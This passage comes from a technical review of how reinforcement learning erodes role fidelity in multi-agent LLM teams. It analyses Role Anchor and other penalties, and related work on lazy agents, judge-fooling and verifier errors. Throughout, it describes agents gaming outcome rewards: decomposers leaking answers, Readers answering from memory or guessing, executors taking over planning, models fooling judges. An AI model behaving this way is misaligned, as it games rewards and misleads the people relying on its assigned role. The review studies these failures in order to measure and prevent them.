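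They measured task scores but not role fidelity. They describe the agents as specialised, and swapping the trained policies between the two roles cut accuracy on the planning task from 96% to 6%. This drop shows that the policies had learned different things, but it doesn't show that either had learned the job described in its prompt. The planner's job was to propose actions and the executor's was to call tools. After training, the executor wrote search algorithms that found the path, while the planner checked the result and delivered the final list of moves. The team performed very well, but the executor seems to have taken over much of the planning.

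AT-GRPO wouldn't prevent this, because it only compares rewards. If the planner message that earned 0.9 in the example above contained the executor's finished code, and the one that earned 0.7 was a proper plan, grouping by role would teach the planner to write code.

### Rewarding each role for its own work

Zhao and colleagues add a reward for each agent's own job to the team's reward:

$$r_{i,t} = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}}_t + r^{\text{local}}_{i,t}$$

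Here $i$ is the agent, $t$ is the turn, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the team reward. In all the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1. In a programming team, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code. The tester's local reward is the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes.

Rewarding each agent for its own output makes it easier to tell which agent did well, since a good tester can earn a reward even when the coder fails. But this local reward may leave out parts of the role. If the tester is rewarded when a correct solution passes its tests, a test that accepts every program would earn the full reward. If only the tests are scored, the tester also isn't penalized for adding a rewritten program to its message. A reward that covered the whole role would also require the tests to reject programs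 with known bugs, and would penalize the tester for doing the coder's work.

Liu, Liang and colleagues argue in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that individual rewards need complicated design for each agent. They instead treat collaboration as a cooperative problem and train the agents for a common goal with MAGRPO, their version of GRPO. This means the designer doesn't have to write a reward for every role, and it avoids conflicts in which one agent raises its own score at the team's expense. Its weakness for role-keeping is that a common goal doesn't favour one division of labour over another that reaches it equally well.

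Rewards defined by role are rare. Zhang assigned a reward type to 51 of the 84 works in a curated survey pool, and only three of those 51 have a reward defined by role. Fifteen use a mixture, and ten use a reward shared by the team. The pool is one researcher's selection and may not represent the whole field.

### Rewarding consistency with the prompt

The most direct option is to reward an agent for matching its prompt. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this for models that play a therapy patient, a student or an ordinary conversation partner. These models can drift from their prompts. A simulated patient with depression, for example, might become cheerful after a single reply from the therapist.

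They use a language model as a judge, written $J$, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Their first measure compares each of the agent's $T$ lines, $r_1$ to $r_T$, with the persona prompt $P$:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The second compares each line with every earlier one and counts a line as inconsistent if it contradicts any of them:

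$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

If a simulated student says in line 2 that she has never studied algebra and in line 6 that she enjoyed it last year, a ten-line conversation scores 8/9, or 0.89, on the second measure. It could still score 1 on the first measure if her persona doesn't mention algebra. The third measure uses questions about the persona, such as whether a patient is comfortable in crowds, to check after each turn whether the conversation so far still implies the right answers.

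Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the simulated person with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each line was one action, and its reward was one of the three consistency scores. They report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. If 20% of lines had conflicted with the persona before training, fewer than 9% would afterwards. Their prompts already contained reminders to stay in character, so training improved on what careful prompting had achieved.

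Abdulhai and colleagues' final test used the judge's score for consistency with the prompt, which was also one of the possible training rewards. A model can learn to produce what a particular judge scores highly, much as a ChatDev agent can learn to print a termination marker. The researchers checked all three measures against human annotations, which makes this less worrying, but a judge that agrees with people on ordinary conversations may be less reliable on conversations from a model trained on its scores.

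Unlike most of the work on training teams, they did measure fidelity to the prompt, but only to a persona, which a judge can usually check by comparing a line with a description. Judging whether a reviewer did its job also requires knowing the state of the work and what the other roles are supposed to do. If a reviewer rejects a program and then approves the corrected version, a careless judge might call this a contradiction, even though the reviewer had a good reason to change its verdict. A reviewer that answers "I don't know" to everything has failed at its job, although a patient who does so stays consistent with almost any persona.

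To adapt this reward to a team, the judge would need the role contracts and the conversation so far, and it would have to check required acts as well as forbidden ones. The designer would then add the result to the task reward with some weight $\lambda$. Suppose the team succeeds with probability $q_{\text{in}}$ when the reviewer stays in role and $q_{\text{over}}$ when it rewrites the program, and the judge misses a fraction $m$ of rewrites. If the judge never wrongly penalises good reviews, staying in role earns more on average only if

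$$\lambda > \frac{q_{\text{over}} - q_{\text{in}}}{1-m}$$

If rewriting raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%, the weight on a perfect judge's score must be above 0.1 to discourage rewriting. If the judge misses half of the rewrites, the weight must be above 0.2. But if the weight is very large, the reviewer could earn most of its reward from harmless, useless comments.

### Rewarding agents for being different

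*Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes MLC (Multi-LLM Cooperation), a framework that learns roles during training. MLC starts with random role assignments and learns an embedding for each role together with the task. The embeddings take the order of speakers into account. Because the models could otherwise all settle into the same behaviour, a role-differentiation module encourages them to behave differently while keeping the team consistent. Li and colleagues report better collaboration on seven datasets.

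Role fidelity doesn't really apply to this method, since the agents have no assigned roles to depart from. It might suit a debate in which the designer wants varied opinions and doesn't mind which agent offers which. It would be risky as the only role reward for a planner and an executor, because they would be just as different if they swapped roles.

### Agents that stop contributing

An agent can also fail its role by leaving the work to others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call such an agent lazy in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied ReMA, an earlier framework in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two share weights but have different prompts, and both receive the reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank messages or repeated what the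 meta-thinking agent had said, so the meta-thinking agent did nearly all the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by preventing the model from attending to that agent's message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents' messages had a substantial effect before training, but the reasoning agent's effect was much smaller afterward. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, barely changed, falling from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems. Adding a prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but didn't restore the reasoning agent's earlier influence.

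They trace part of the problem to how ReMA averages over turns. ReMA divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt, $T$. If two attempts begin the same way and both succeed, one after two turns and the other after six, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second, so the shorter attempt has three times the influence on what the agent does where they diverge. Blank replies and summaries tended to occur in shorter attempts early in training, so the agent learned to produce more of them.

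Zhang and colleagues also say that short failures receive a smaller penalty than long ones. Their formula implies the opposite, since a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by six. The averaging therefore favours short successes and long failures. How strongly it encourages laziness depends on how often the team succeeds.

Removing the division by $T$ reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The full method, Dr. MAMR, also rewards messages that influence the next message. It averages this influence over similar messages from different attempts, which makes the estimate less noisy. Another reward trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that work has become misleading. The highest MATH500 score in the comparison, 78.4%, appears to come from this method.

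Zhang and colleagues measured contribution and task score, but these don't show whether an agent kept its role. A reasoning agent that takes over the planning would have plenty of influence. A reward for influence could also teach a reviewer to invent faults, because correctly approving a good program may have little influence. As with preference pairs, the check against the role contract should come first.

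### Orchestrators that don't delegate

An orchestrator keeps its role by delegating work to other agents, but a reward for the final answer may discourage this. Early in training, its instructions may be vague and the sub-agents may misunderstand them. If the orchestrator succeeds 70% of the time alone and 60% of the time when it delegates, training will favour working alone. The orchestrator will then delegate less and get less practice at writing good instructions, even if delegation would eventually have succeeded 90% of the time.

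A bonus for delegation can get the orchestrator past this stage. In this example, any bonus above 0.1 would make delegation the better choice. But a bonus that depends only on the number of sub-agents encourages the orchestrator to start dozens of pointless ones. Giving the bonus only for subtasks that a sub-agent completes and whose results are used in the final answer would reduce this. Lowering the bonus once the orchestrator has learned to delegate would also help.

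Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator in Zhang's survey. Moonshot trained it using Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. These figures don't show whether the agents kept to their roles, because an orchestrator could start 100 agents, ignore their replies and solve the problem itself. To help detect this, researchers could replace the sub-agents' replies with wrong ones and check whether the final answer changes.

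## Holding roles when only the final answer is rewarded

An outcome reward gives an agent no reason to stay in its role if leaving the role makes a right answer more likely. The agent can then drift from its role during training, and Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this. They trained two small question-answering pipelines, rewarding only the final answer, and checked whether each module still did its own job. They then repeated the training with a penalty called Role Anchor, which is meant to preserve the role prompt's effect on each module.

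### Two pipelines and their shortcuts

The decomposer pipeline answers questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. The decomposer (Qwen2.5-7B) also sees the supporting passages and writes two to four sub-questions for the solver (Qwen2.5-0.5B).

The solver is so weak that honest decomposition often fails. Suppose it gets each of two sub-questions right half the time, so an honest attempt succeeds 25% of the time. If the decomposer can work out the final answer itself 60% of the time, and the solver copies it correctly 95% of the time, leaking the answer to the solver succeeds 57% of the time. Training compares four attempts at each question, and if the only successful attempt is one that leaked the answer, training reinforces that attempt.

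The second pipeline answers yes-or-no questions from the HotpotQA dataset. A query generator turns the question into a search query, a frozen retriever finds a Wikipedia passage by matching terms, and a Reader answers. The query generator and the Reader both run on Qwen2.5-3B. The Reader's role prompt tells it to use the passages, to say so if they don't support an answer, and not to rely on conflicting outside knowledge.

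The retriever sometimes finds the wrong passage. A Reader that follows its prompt then gets no reward, while one that answers from memory may still be right. The reward also favors guessing on yes-or-no questions, because a guess is right about half the time, while honestly reporting that the passages don't contain the answer is never counted as correct.

Cao and colleagues trained both pipelines for ten epochs, or passes through the data, with three random seeds. The Reader pipeline first had three epochs of supervised fine-tuning, while the decomposer pipeline started from the untrained model.

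### Training on the outcome alone

During training, the decomposer pipeline's accuracy rose from about 0.24 to 0.55, and the share of sub-questions containing an answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60. That share increased in every seed, by a factor of two to five.

Most of this happened after epoch 4, when the insertion rate tripled in a single epoch. One plausible reason is that the group baseline can favour leaking only when a group contains both leaking and honest attempts. If 14% of attempts leak, about 45% of groups of four contain both kinds. If 50% leak, about 88% do. More leaking therefore produces more of the comparisons that reinforce it, at least until nearly every attempt leaks. A designer who checks for drift only in the first few epochs could miss the jump.

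The Reader changed more gradually. Its evidence-following accuracy, measured on passages altered to support the opposite answer, fell from 0.86 to 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.506. Cao and colleagues report 0.589 for epoch 9 in their results table, so the 0.54 figure may come from a different point in training.

They conclude that the Reader learned to answer from memory, but their other probe makes this less certain. When they replaced the passage with an unrelated one, the trained Reader was right 19% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model under the same role prompt. So reinforcement learning hadn't made the Reader better than the untrained model at answering without evidence. The initial fine-tuning had presumably made it more cautious, since evidence-following rose from 0.66 in the untrained model to 0.86 when reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning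 may have partly undone that caution.

The Reader's overall accuracy of 0.447 is also oddly low for yes-or-no questions. The floor of 0.506 corresponds to 89 of the 176 test questions, which suggests an almost even split between yes and no, so a Reader that always answered yes would score about 50%. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning could have come from answering more often when the passage was unhelpful, either from memory or by guessing. Both break the Reader's role, and guessing is even less useful to the user.

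*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes replacing the evidence a medical agent had retrieved with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points, from 74.6% to 69.4%, for a version trained only on outcomes, and by 8.4 points for a version with only supervised fine-tuning. A version that was also rewarded for faithfulness to the evidence lost 16.6 points. Outcome training seems to have reduced reliance on the evidence here too, though the drop was only about three points smaller than with supervised fine-tuning.

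### Why the training record can't reveal the shortcut

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that looking for drift in the training logs, such as a sudden jump in reward or an unusual pattern of updates, can't work in general. They study a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose there are two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. Training produces the same record in both, because the rewards, updates and saved weights depend only on what the checker accepts. Any alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds.

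The argument carries over to roles if "correct" means "right and reached in role". A right answer earns the outcome reward however the team divided the work. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on this record is guaranteed to reduce the bad successes without also reducing the good ones.

These limits apply only to guarantees, so a method may still work on a particular task. But any method that reliably protects roles needs information from outside the reward, such as from a judge, a probe or a person who reads transcripts. Role Anchor gets this information from the role prompt.

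### Deriving Role Anchor

Cao and colleagues run the same weights under two prompts, the role prompt $s_r$ and a neutral prompt $s_0$ without the role's special instructions. For each candidate next token $v$ after the text so far, $h$, they calculate

$$u_\theta(h,v)=\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid s_r,h)}{p_\theta(v\mid s_0,h)}$$

A token's role utility is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely and negative if the prompt makes it less likely.

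Suppose a decomposer has written "What is the population of". Under the neutral prompt, it gives "#1" a probability of 0.3 and "Nepal" 0.4. Under the role prompt, it gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The role utility is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for "#1" and $\log 0.25$, or about −1.39, for "Nepal".

The name comes from a mathematical identity. The model's predictions under the role prompt are exactly those that maximise expected role utility minus the KL divergence from its predictions under the neutral prompt. The method doesn't depend on this interpretation.

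Only the differences between tokens' utilities matter for behaviour. Adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, because probabilities must add up to 1. To remove such constants, Cao and colleagues subtract the average over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates, the five tokens that the current model finds most likely:

$$\bar u_\theta(h,v)=u_\theta(h,v)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{v'\in\mathcal{C}}u_\theta(h,v')$$

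Without centring, the penalty would apply to harmless learning. For example, three tokens might have neutral probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a role prompt might double the weight of the first. After rescaling, the probabilities under the role prompt are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If training changes the neutral probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the role prompt still doubles the first token's weight, the probabilities under the role prompt become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The prompt has the same relative effect as before, but all three utilities have fallen by 0.18, a shift that centring removes.

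The penalty compares the centred utilities with those of a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Let $d_t(v)$ be the difference between the two for candidate $v$ at position $t$. With $k$ candidates at each of $T$ positions, the loss is the average squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{role}}=\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{C}_t}d_t(v)^2$$

For example, three candidate tokens might have utilities of 1, 0 and −1 in the frozen model and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after training. The reference values already average zero. The trained values average 0.33, so centring gives 0.17, −0.03 and −0.13. The differences from the reference are −0.83, −0.03 and 0.87, and the mean of their squares is about 0.48.

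Before training, switching from the neutral prompt to the role prompt multiplied the odds of the first token over the third by $e^2$, or 7.4. After training, the same switch multiplies them by only $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, so the role prompt has lost most of its influence. If the trained utilities had been 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, centring would have returned them to 1, 0 and −1, and the loss would be zero.

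Training then maximises the reward minus the penalty for every module with a role:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)]-\lambda\sum_i\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{role}}(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. If $\lambda$ is finite, the reward can still outweigh the penalty, so some drift may remain.

### Results and cost

Cao and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 for the Reader pipeline and 1 for the decomposer pipeline. The figures are averages over three seeds at epoch 9.

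| Pipeline | Measure | Outcome reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader | Evidence-following accuracy | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Reader | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| Decomposer | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer | Answer-insertion rate | 0.596 | 0.143 |

With the anchor, both modules stayed about as faithful to their roles as they were before reinforcement learning. Compared with unanchored training, the Reader pipeline scored 6.7 points lower on accuracy (about 12 of the 176 test questions) and 28 points higher on evidence-following. The decomposer pipeline scored 25 points lower on accuracy.

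A sweep over anchor strengths suggests that a light anchor can be enough for the Reader. At a weight of 0.02, evidence-following was 0.90 and accuracy was 0.41, compared with 0.75 and 0.34 without an anchor. Higher weights reduced accuracy without improving evidence-following much. For the decomposer, insertion fell almost steadily as the weight increased. Its accuracy dropped at weights between 0.1 and 0.5, then partly recovered to 0.35 at a weight of 1.

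However, the sweep's results don't match the main table's. The unanchored Reader's accuracy is 0.34 in the sweep and 0.447 in the table, so a weight of 0.02 improved accuracy only relative to the sweep's own baseline. With a weight of 1, the anchored decomposer scores 0.35 in the sweep and 0.297 in the table. Cao and colleagues suggest that accuracy recovered at the end of the sweep because a strong anchor made the decomposer find a legitimate strategy, but noise could also explain the recovery, since two results for the same setting differ by five points.

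The anchor needs two extra passes through the frozen reference model, which added about 22% to training time for the Reader pipeline and 18% for the decomposer pipeline. The longest run, which used the anchor, took 4.7 hours on one A100 GPU. With LoRA, the reference model takes little extra memory because it shares the base model's weights.

Before training, the team should confirm that the role prompt produces better probe scores than the neutral one, as it did for both untrained models. If it doesn't, there is no useful effect to preserve and the prompt needs rewriting. The Reader's anchor used the fine-tuned model as its reference, but the check covered only the untrained one. Fine-tuning can change how much a prompt matters, so the check should use whichever model will serve as the reference.

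### How much of the gain was role violation?

Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the decomposer pipeline's apparent gain disappeared when Role Anchor kept the decomposer in its role. They attribute that share of the gain to the decomposer doing the solver's job.

The averages give a slightly lower figure. Training raised accuracy by 0.310 without the anchor and by 0.057 with it, so the share that vanished is

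$$\frac{0.310-0.057}{0.310}\approx 82\%$$

The 86% is the average of the shares calculated for each seed, which may differ from the share calculated from the averages. If its 19-point spread is the standard deviation across the three seeds, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 39% to well over 100%.

The share of the gain that vanishes also depends on the setting. If the anchored accuracy were the sweep's 0.35, with the other figures unchanged, only 65% of the gain would have vanished. At the intermediate weights, where accuracy was lower, the share would be larger. The half-billion-parameter solver can gain little from better sub-questions, and Cao and colleagues chose it partly because it increases the pressure to leak. With a more capable solver, honest decomposition would probably account for more of the improvement.

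More fundamentally, the calculation measures everything the anchor removed, which equals the contribution of role violation only if the anchor removed nothing else. A more direct test would be to replace each answer inserted into the unanchored decomposer's sub-questions with the appropriate reference, such as "#1", and run the solver again. The drop in accuracy would show how much the trained pipeline depends on the leaks.

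Most of the gain probably came from leaking, given how often the decomposer did it by the end. The experiment supports that conclusion much better than it supports the specific figure of 86%.

### Does the anchor block legitimate learning?

Role Anchor might preserve roles simply by preventing the modules from learning. Cao and colleagues give two kinds of evidence against this.

Accuracy still improved with the anchor in both pipelines. This is fairly persuasive evidence that learning survived in the Reader, which reportedly kept most of its gain. The anchored decomposer improved by 5.7 points, or about 11 of 200 test questions, which is too small a gain to show that much of its learning survived.

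They also examined the changes to the adapters' weights after each epoch. The cosine similarity between consecutive change vectors shows whether training keeps moving the weights in the same direction. For the decomposer, the average similarity was 0.36 without the anchor and 0.07 with it, about what one would expect from random vectors. For the Reader, it was 0.32 without the anchor and 0.20 with it. The unanchored decomposer's updates were most consistent around epochs 4 and 5, with a similarity of 0.55, just as leaking began to rise sharply.

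To find out whether the anchor blocks drift in particular, they defined a drift direction as the average unanchored update during the epochs with the most drift. They then measured how far each run's updates pointed that way:

| Pipeline | Outcome reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Reader | +0.22 | +0.006 |

They conclude that the anchor redirects learning away from drift instead of suppressing it. But the drift direction contains everything the unanchored model learned in those epochs, good or bad. If the anchor had removed only the drift, one might expect the anchored and unanchored updates to overlap somewhat, because both would include the same legitimate learning. Yet the Reader's anchored updates have almost no component in the drift direction, even though the Reader supposedly kept most of its legitimate learning.

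A low overlap may not mean much. Many different pairs of LoRA's thin matrices have the same product, so two runs can learn the same thing with adapters that look unrelated. Comparing two unanchored runs with different seeds would show how much overlap to expect from models that have drifted in the same way. If their overlap is also near zero, the gradient analysis provides no evidence about drift.

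The best test would use a task where legitimate learning is easy to recognise. For example, one could train the decomposer on data where leaking doesn't help because the solver can answer every well-written sub-question. If the anchored decomposer improved as much as the unanchored one, the anchor would pass the test.

### What the anchor does and doesn't preserve

Role Anchor holds the difference between a module's behaviour under two prompts constant, so it does not penalise drift that changes both behaviours equally. Cao and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the model get better at its task, but it also leaves room for the drift they want to prevent.

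The untrained decomposer's insertion rates are 13% under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one. If we treat insertion as a single choice between leaking and not leaking, and training multiplies the odds of leaking by ten under both prompts, the rates would rise to 60% and 73%. The loss would be zero because the role prompt still changes the odds by the same factor, but the decomposer would now leak as often as the unanchored one did.

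This didn't happen in the experiment, where insertion stayed near 14%. The reward acts on text written under the role prompt, so it may change behaviour there more than under the neutral prompt. But the model uses the same weights under both prompts, and the decomposer's two prompts are very similar. Both call it a question decomposer and ask for references such as "#1". The neutral prompt mainly omits the ban on writing answers and the examples that go with it, so what the decomposer learns under one prompt could easily carry over to the other. Measuring the insertion rate under the neutral prompt after training would show whether it had. A team that uses Role Anchor should keep running its probes even when the loss stays low.

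The choice of neutral prompt therefore determines what the anchor protects. A role can depend on very little text. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes a team of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer whose division of work depended on a single prohibition in the Planner's prompt. In one comparison using gpt-oss-120b, all three agents gave their own final answer in 12% of opening rounds with role prompts and in 82% without them. If the neutral prompt also contains such a prohibition, the difference between the prompts won't include it, and the anchor won't protect it.

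The anchor also preserves the role prompt's failures. The anchored decomposer still put an answer into one in seven sub-questions, about as often as before training. Because the penalty squares the difference, it discourages training from strengthening the role prompt's effect as well as from weakening it. Cao and colleagues defend this by arguing that training should rarely make a prompt's influence much stronger. But a designer would want a stronger influence from a prompt that reduces leaking only from 21% to 13%.

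Moya and colleagues demonstrate the general problem with a related penalty, which keeps the relative probability of two answers close to its value in the reference model. If the current model favours the correct answer more than the reference model did, the penalty weakens that preference and makes errors more common. A version of Role Anchor that penalised only the weakening of a prompt's effect might avoid this, provided the effect was initially in the right direction.

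Long messages may also weaken the anchor, because the loss averages over token positions. A loss of 0.48 at one position in a 50-token message adds only about 0.01 to the total. In a 2,000-token review, one forbidden instruction would barely change the loss. The decomposer's messages are short, which may have helped the anchor work.

Role Anchor also needs trainable weights and token probabilities, so teams that access models through an ordinary commercial interface can't use it. Maliha and colleagues handle agents built on such models by rewriting messages at run time. Role Anchor doesn't suit systems that train the prompt itself either, because the prompt's effect is supposed to change during that training.

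The evidence so far comes from two pipelines, each run with three seeds, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and tests of 176 and 200 questions. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. All the reported experiments together took about 120 hours on a single processor, so a replication would need little compute.

### Comparison with a KL penalty

Cao and colleagues compared Role Anchor only with training that had no anchor. They didn't test an ordinary KL penalty, which many training programs already include, so it is unknown whether Role Anchor gives a better trade-off between accuracy and role fidelity than a KL penalty does.

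The two penalties respond to different things. In the earlier example with three tokens, training improved the model's predictions while the role prompt kept its effect. The anchor penalty is zero there, while the KL divergence under the role prompt is 0.16. In the example where leaking rises from 13% to 60% under the role prompt and just as sharply under the neutral one, the anchor penalty is again zero, but the KL divergence is 0.60. A KL penalty therefore discourages harmful changes that Role Anchor misses, but it also discourages useful ones. Using a light KL penalty alongside the anchor seems worth trying.

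A KL penalty strong enough to guarantee role fidelity by itself would prevent most learning. Moya and colleagues show that, under idealised training that starts at the reference model, the divergence over whole responses can't exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial success rate and $\beta$ the penalty's weight. The probability of any kind of response can then change by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}$$

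For a pipeline that starts at 24% accuracy, a weight of 10 limits any increase in leaking to 19.5 percentage points. But the limit applies to every kind of response, so accuracy can't rise by more than 19.5 points either. The actual change may be much smaller, and may be in either direction.

In two experiments on other kinds of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task properly, a stronger KL penalty did not help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model that it could fool. Varying the KL weight from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference to how much the model hacked the reward, according to a stronger judge. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training would have reduced hacking on its own, but raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%,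 because it held the model to its original mixture of proper and hacked successes. Neither experiment involved roles, but a decomposer that leaks in 13% of sub-questions also starts with such a mixture, so a strong KL penalty could preserve its leaks.

### Comparison with context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) traces it to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021, who minimised the KL divergence between the prompted and unprompted models' predictions. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model being trained writes the text on which the two sets of predictions are compared. This version was more accurate than the original method when distilling medical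 and safety prompts into Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

A perfectly distilled module behaves the same with and without the prompt, so every role utility is zero. In the three-token example, moving from utilities of 1, 0 and −1 to zero gives a loss of 0.67, higher than the 0.48 for the module that had partly drifted, even though the distilled module could be performing its role perfectly. A high Role Anchor loss shows that the prompt's influence has changed, which only sometimes means that the module follows its role less closely.

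In practice, distillation doesn't always make the prompt irrelevant, and restoring the prompt can do harm. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and hints into models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, testing 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, the distilled model became less accurate when it received the original text again. The distilled Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of a set of medical questions correctly without its prompt and 65.3% with it. With the prompt, it got 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong. A team could run into this problem if it distilled a reviewer's role into an adapter and then used the adapter in a framework that automatically sends every agent a role prompt.

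Wang and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the model's predictions with the prompt towards its predictions without it. For Llama-3.2-3B, this raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3% and reduced overturned answers to 1.6%. The penalty is meant to remove the difference between these predictions, which Role Anchor is meant to keep. It also hurt performance where the prompt was still useful. In one navigation game, the win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. All their results come from a single seed.

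Distillation makes sense for an agent that will only play one role, if the prompted behaviour is good enough to copy. It doesn't by itself prevent drift if reinforcement learning follows, because an outcome reward can change a distilled agent too. *OPSRD* (2026) describes a form of distillation that takes a role prompt's preferences among next tokens, much as Role Anchor does, and trains them into a model that works without the prompt. The method is meant to improve reasoning, and the paper doesn't test a division of labour.

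### Penalising the act itself

Role Anchor never checks whether a sub-question contains an answer. Work on AI tutors is more direct and tests during training whether the tutor gives away the answer. A tutor has much the same conflict as the decomposer, because the student is more likely to finish with the right answer if the tutor reveals it.

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes tutors trained with reinforcement learning on conversations with a simulated student. A judge model checks whether the tutor revealed the solution in each conversation. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) gives a more exact rule. Its judge rejects a conversation if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out everything but the arithmetic. The judge must quote the offending message, and the verdict is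 the majority of three votes.

A hint phrased as a question, such as "What do you get when you factor out x?", still counts as giving away the method. A judge with a similar rule for decomposers could catch the unnamed hints that the answer-insertion probe misses.

A rule like this would penalise leaking regardless of how the model behaved under a neutral prompt, and it could reduce the leaks that the untrained decomposer already produced. The trained model may learn to get around the judge, though, and the designer has to write a separate rule for each role. Role Anchor avoids most of that work, but it needs a role prompt that already has the right effect.

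A checker can also reward each stage of the work. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a planning system in which an Actor writes a formal specification and an Editor repairs it. If only the repaired version earns a reward, the Actor can be rewarded for a bad draft that the Editor fixed. The paper's remedy is to reward the Actor for the first draft. To do the same for the decomposer, the designer would need to score the sub-questions themselves and reject leaks, which could otherwise score highest.

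## Testing whether role-keeping carries over to unseen teams

Training can teach an agent to keep its role in one particular team, but teams change. A designer may upgrade one model, add a second tester, or have the reviewer read the plan before anyone writes code. Whether the agent still keeps its role may depend on the type of change, so it helps to separate five kinds of novelty:

- new tasks, with the team unchanged;
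- new partners, meaning different models or differently trained copies in the other roles;
- a new communication order, such as a review that comes before the coding instead of after it;
- a new team size, such as a second executor with the same instructions as the first;
- new roles, whose descriptions did not occur in training.

There is reasonable evidence about new tasks, a little indirect evidence about new partners, and almost none about the other three.

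### New tasks

Zhou et al. and Yang et al. both trained their adapters on SWE-Dev, where the task is to add features to existing code, and tested them on SRDD, where the task is to write small new programs. Yang et al. did this in MetaGPT as well as ChatDev.

| Team | Measured by | Overstepping rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | Zhou and colleagues | 81.3% | 15.5% |
| ChatDev, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhou and colleagues | 62.3% | 0% |
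| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | Yang and colleagues | 42.7% | 11.5% |
| MetaGPT, Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 25.3% | 19.3% |

In Zhou and colleagues' test, Qwen's rate of overstepping fell by 81% on SRDD, about the same as the 82% fall on SWE-Dev itself. Llama's agents didn't overstep in any of the 1,200 tasks. But these rates probably depend on the termination marker, and an agent that has learned to print a marker will probably print it whatever the request. Yang and colleagues' result for ChatDev is more convincing, because they measured a 73% reduction using a judge that ignores formatting.

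The MetaGPT adapters helped much less. The number of lapses fell from 423 to 247, but the share of tasks with a lapse fell by only six points. Adding examples to the prompts worked about as well without any training, with lapses in 18.8% of tasks. The main results give the adapters' rates only on SRDD, so it isn't clear whether the MetaGPT adapters never learned their roles or learned something that didn't carry over. Testing them on unused SWE-Dev tasks would show which happened.

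Zhou and colleagues say that their experiments support the "generalizability" of their approach. The experiments support this only for new requests in the same line of work, since the tuned agents kept the same role prompts, partners and framework.

The held-out tests of DriCo, a system for teams that play a cooperative cooking game, also involve new tasks rather than unfamiliar teams. *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*, by Park, Kang and Kwon, describes a coordinator that gathers what each agent sees and builds a shared context for the team. The "held-out configurations" in their benchmark, LLM-Overcooked, are new recipe compositions in kitchen layouts that the agents already know.

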